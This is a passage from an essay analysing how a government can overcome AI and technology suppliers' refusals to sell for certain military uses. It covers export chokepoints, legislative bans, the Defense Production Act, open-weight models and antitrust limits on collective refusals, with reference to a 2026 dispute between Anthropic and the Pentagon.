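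Clayton and colleagues conclude that pressing a government is more attractive when the powerful country objects more strongly to the equipment, and that pressing firms is more attractive when the equipment depends more on wide adoption. They assume that governments do nothing to protect their firms from this pressure, which they admit is a significant simplification. The advantage of pressing firms also depends on there being many small ones that can be pressed one at a time, and ASML is a single large company.

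A government that tries to break a refusal by negotiating with suppliers one at a time has the same advantage, because no supplier considers the others' losses.

### Control of something every supplier needs

If all the suppliers depend on one firm for an essential input, that firm can block supply to the state on its own, as the only maker of one part could in the earlier three-part system.

Cutting off every supplier would also deprive all their other customers. A more practical policy is to provide the input only to firms that do not sell to the government in question. For a supplier that cannot work without the input, this amounts to a fine equal to the value of its whole business. The United States already uses this principle in its export rules, claiming authority over certain foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology. The controls on chipmaking tools show both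 how effective this leverage can be and how strongly it encourages the target to find substitutes.

For AI, the obvious inputs are advanced chips and data centres. A chip maker has little influence over a developer that already has its chips, and cannot tell what the developer's customers do with the model. A cloud company that rents out computing power could stop service immediately. But the largest cloud companies are also major government contractors, so they are unlikely to punish a developer for selling to the government. If an input comes from only one firm, the government also has only that firm to pressure.

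### Laws against the use

A legislature can forbid the government to use a technology in a certain way. Suppliers' willingness to sell then no longer determines whether that use goes ahead, because an agency that obeys the law has no reason to pay for it. This removes the 5 and the 2 from the supplier game.

The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" would make such a law unusually effective. If Congress banned a use, every contract with that wording would exclude it from that day, including contracts with firms that had never objected. A legal commentary in Reason (2026) argued during the dispute that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict the purchase of personal data without a warrant, one of Anthropic's main concerns, but the Senate did not pass it.

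Legal bans often leave out the uses that worry suppliers most. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some police uses of facial recognition, among other practices, but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ban also works only if somebody can check compliance. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Finally, a ban needs a legislature and courts that can restrain the government, so it cannot restrain a dictatorship, where refusal by foreign suppliers may be the only outside limit.

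### Buying from several suppliers and compelling one

The simplest protection against a refusal is a second supplier already under contract. The government pays in advance to connect both systems and train people on both, so it has already covered the cost of switching if one supplier refuses.

If every supplier refuses, a government may be able to force one to sell. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, against Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three remaining parts. Title I allows the President to make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defence requires it. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and some further powers. The Act offers no simple way to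 seize a model. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

No court has tested whether Title I could have overridden Anthropic's limits. Lawfare, a legal publication, says the government could have demanded either the same model without the contract's restrictions or one that Anthropic had retrained to remove its safeguards. The first demand is easier to defend because the product stays the same. The second raises the question of whether the Act can make a company produce something it does not already make. Business Today (2026) notes that the law has traditionally governed priorities and supply, and does not usually let the government dictate a product's design.

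The regulations under the Act give a company arguments against both demands. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was part of its normal terms, and that a retrained Claude was an item it did not supply. The government could have replied that a seller's terms cannot defeat the purpose of a defence law. A court might also have had to decide whether forced retraining violates the company's freedom of speech.

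Another condition fits the Anthropic dispute badly. Before using Title I, the Congressional Research Service reports, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Having those alternatives made the company's refusal easier to overcome, but it also weakened the legal case for compulsion. Scarcity would have been much easier to show if all the developers had refused, so the Act most threatens a refusal that is close to succeeding.

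The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the Act in favour of the designation and the ban.

Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed for part of autumn 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies cannot award new priority contracts during a lapse. In December 2025, Congress extended the powers to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a stopgap spending law, moves the date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR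 Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap law was in place by early September.

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Since presidents can declare national emergencies, this may not restrain them much. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have turned the law into a general tool of economic intervention.

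### State-built systems and open-weight models

A government can also try to make the technology domestically, as North Korea did with plutonium and China is doing with lithography machines. With AI, it would need chips, engineers and a great deal of money to train a leading model from scratch, but it can avoid most of this by starting with an open-weight model.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. A developer that publishes them lets anybody with suitable computers run the model, modify it or retrain it to comply with requests it would have declined. The developer can change its licence or stop publishing later versions, but it cannot withdraw the copies people already have. In the basic model, the developer's s therefore stays at 1 permanently. Meta's licence for its open-weight model Llama prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in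 2024 that Chinese researchers with links to the army had adapted an early version for military intelligence.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. An American agency would hesitate to put a Chinese model on classified computers for fear of hidden flaws, though American companies publish open-weight models too. Anyone who uses an open-weight model also has to provide the engineers and computers that a commercial supplier would otherwise provide.

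Open-weight models limit how much a government loses when closed developers refuse to supply it. Suppose two closed models score 100 and 95 for quality and the best open model scores 80. If all the closed developers refuse, the best model the government can get drops from 100 to 80, not to zero. If the government needs a score of only 75, the refusal can't stop it. And if open models match today's best closed models within months, a joint refusal can at most delay a use that today's best models make possible.

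### When competitors agree to refuse

Private suppliers in the United States face a legal obstacle to organising a refusal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of some agreements, but treat others, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. Companies risk fines and damages of three times the harm they cause, and executives risk prison.

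A refusal to serve a government can break antitrust law. In September 1983 about 100 lawyers whom the city of Washington regularly paid to defend poor people stopped taking new cases until it paid them more. The city soon raised their fees to $35 an hour. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. The lawyers said that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. The Court was willing to assume that their cause was good, but still ruled against them because competitors had agreed to withhold their services to get a higher price.

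The lawyers relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had stopped buying from white merchants to press for racial equality. The merchants sued, and a state court ordered the boycotters to pay $1.25 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that the First Amendment protects a peaceful political boycott. In the lawyers' case eight years later, the Court answered that the Mississippi boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves.

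An agreement among AI developers to refuse the Pentagon certain uses would partly resemble each case. The developers would be competitors withholding a service from a government, as the lawyers were, but they would be asking for limits on use instead of more money. The Supreme Court has not settled how antitrust law treats such an agreement. A good purpose might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In a labour law case, the Court also refused to protect dockworkers who had stopped handling Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, although they wanted nothing for themselves.

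The law applies to agreements, so a supplier that decides for itself is much safer legally. A firm may generally choose its customers, and several firms may adopt the same policy for their own reasons, even if each knows what the others have done. The drug companies that restricted sales for executions did so one at a time, and Anthropic also decided alone.

However, courts can infer an agreement without a signed document. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Court held that this was enough to show a conspiracy, because each knew that the plan needed the others. Suppliers in a stag hunt need the same kind of knowledge. If executives at Google and OpenAI had answered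 their employees' open letter by exchanging promises, they would have reduced their uncertainty about each other but also created evidence against themselves.

Antitrust law therefore obstructs the two most promising private remedies. A pact that binds once everyone has signed is clearly an agreement, and paying a rival to turn down a sale looks like an illegal division of the market. Governments and independent charities can pay suppliers to refuse with less legal risk, as long as they do not relay promises between competitors.

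Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a ban on a military use of their models, although they might not be allowed to agree among themselves to refuse that use. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but a government is unlikely to sponsor an agreement not to supply it.

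### The case against giving suppliers this power

Even people who dislike a particular government policy may not want suppliers to be able to stop it, because voters can replace a government but not a company's board. If three or four firms could together deny the military a technology, officials would need those firms' consent for policies that the legislature had approved and the courts had upheld.

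Firms that could withhold a surveillance system could use the same power to withhold air defences, or to demand lower taxes and weaker regulation in return for supplying them. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused because he feared the war would escalate. People disagree about whether he was right, but Ukrainian voters had no way to hold him to account.

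Defenders of refusal reply that a democratic government's right to decide does not oblige every citizen to help. A doctor can decline to take part in an execution without claiming a veto over the death penalty. Elections are also a weak check on programmes that voters do not know about, and a majority may approve of surveillance that mainly affects a minority. The Center for American Progress framed the Anthropic dispute as being about whether a company can set the terms on which it sells its products. If it cannot, the government can force any firm whose work it finds useful to supply it.

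Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends largely on how many alternative suppliers there are. When a government can buy elsewhere, a firm that refuses withdraws only its own labour and does not stop the policy, so the democratic objection to its refusal is weak. The objection is much stronger when one firm controls an irreplaceable input, or when all the suppliers act together, because their refusal then decides the policy. A dictatorship has little claim to the objection in either case, though its foreign suppliers would still be exercising power that nobody elected them to hold.
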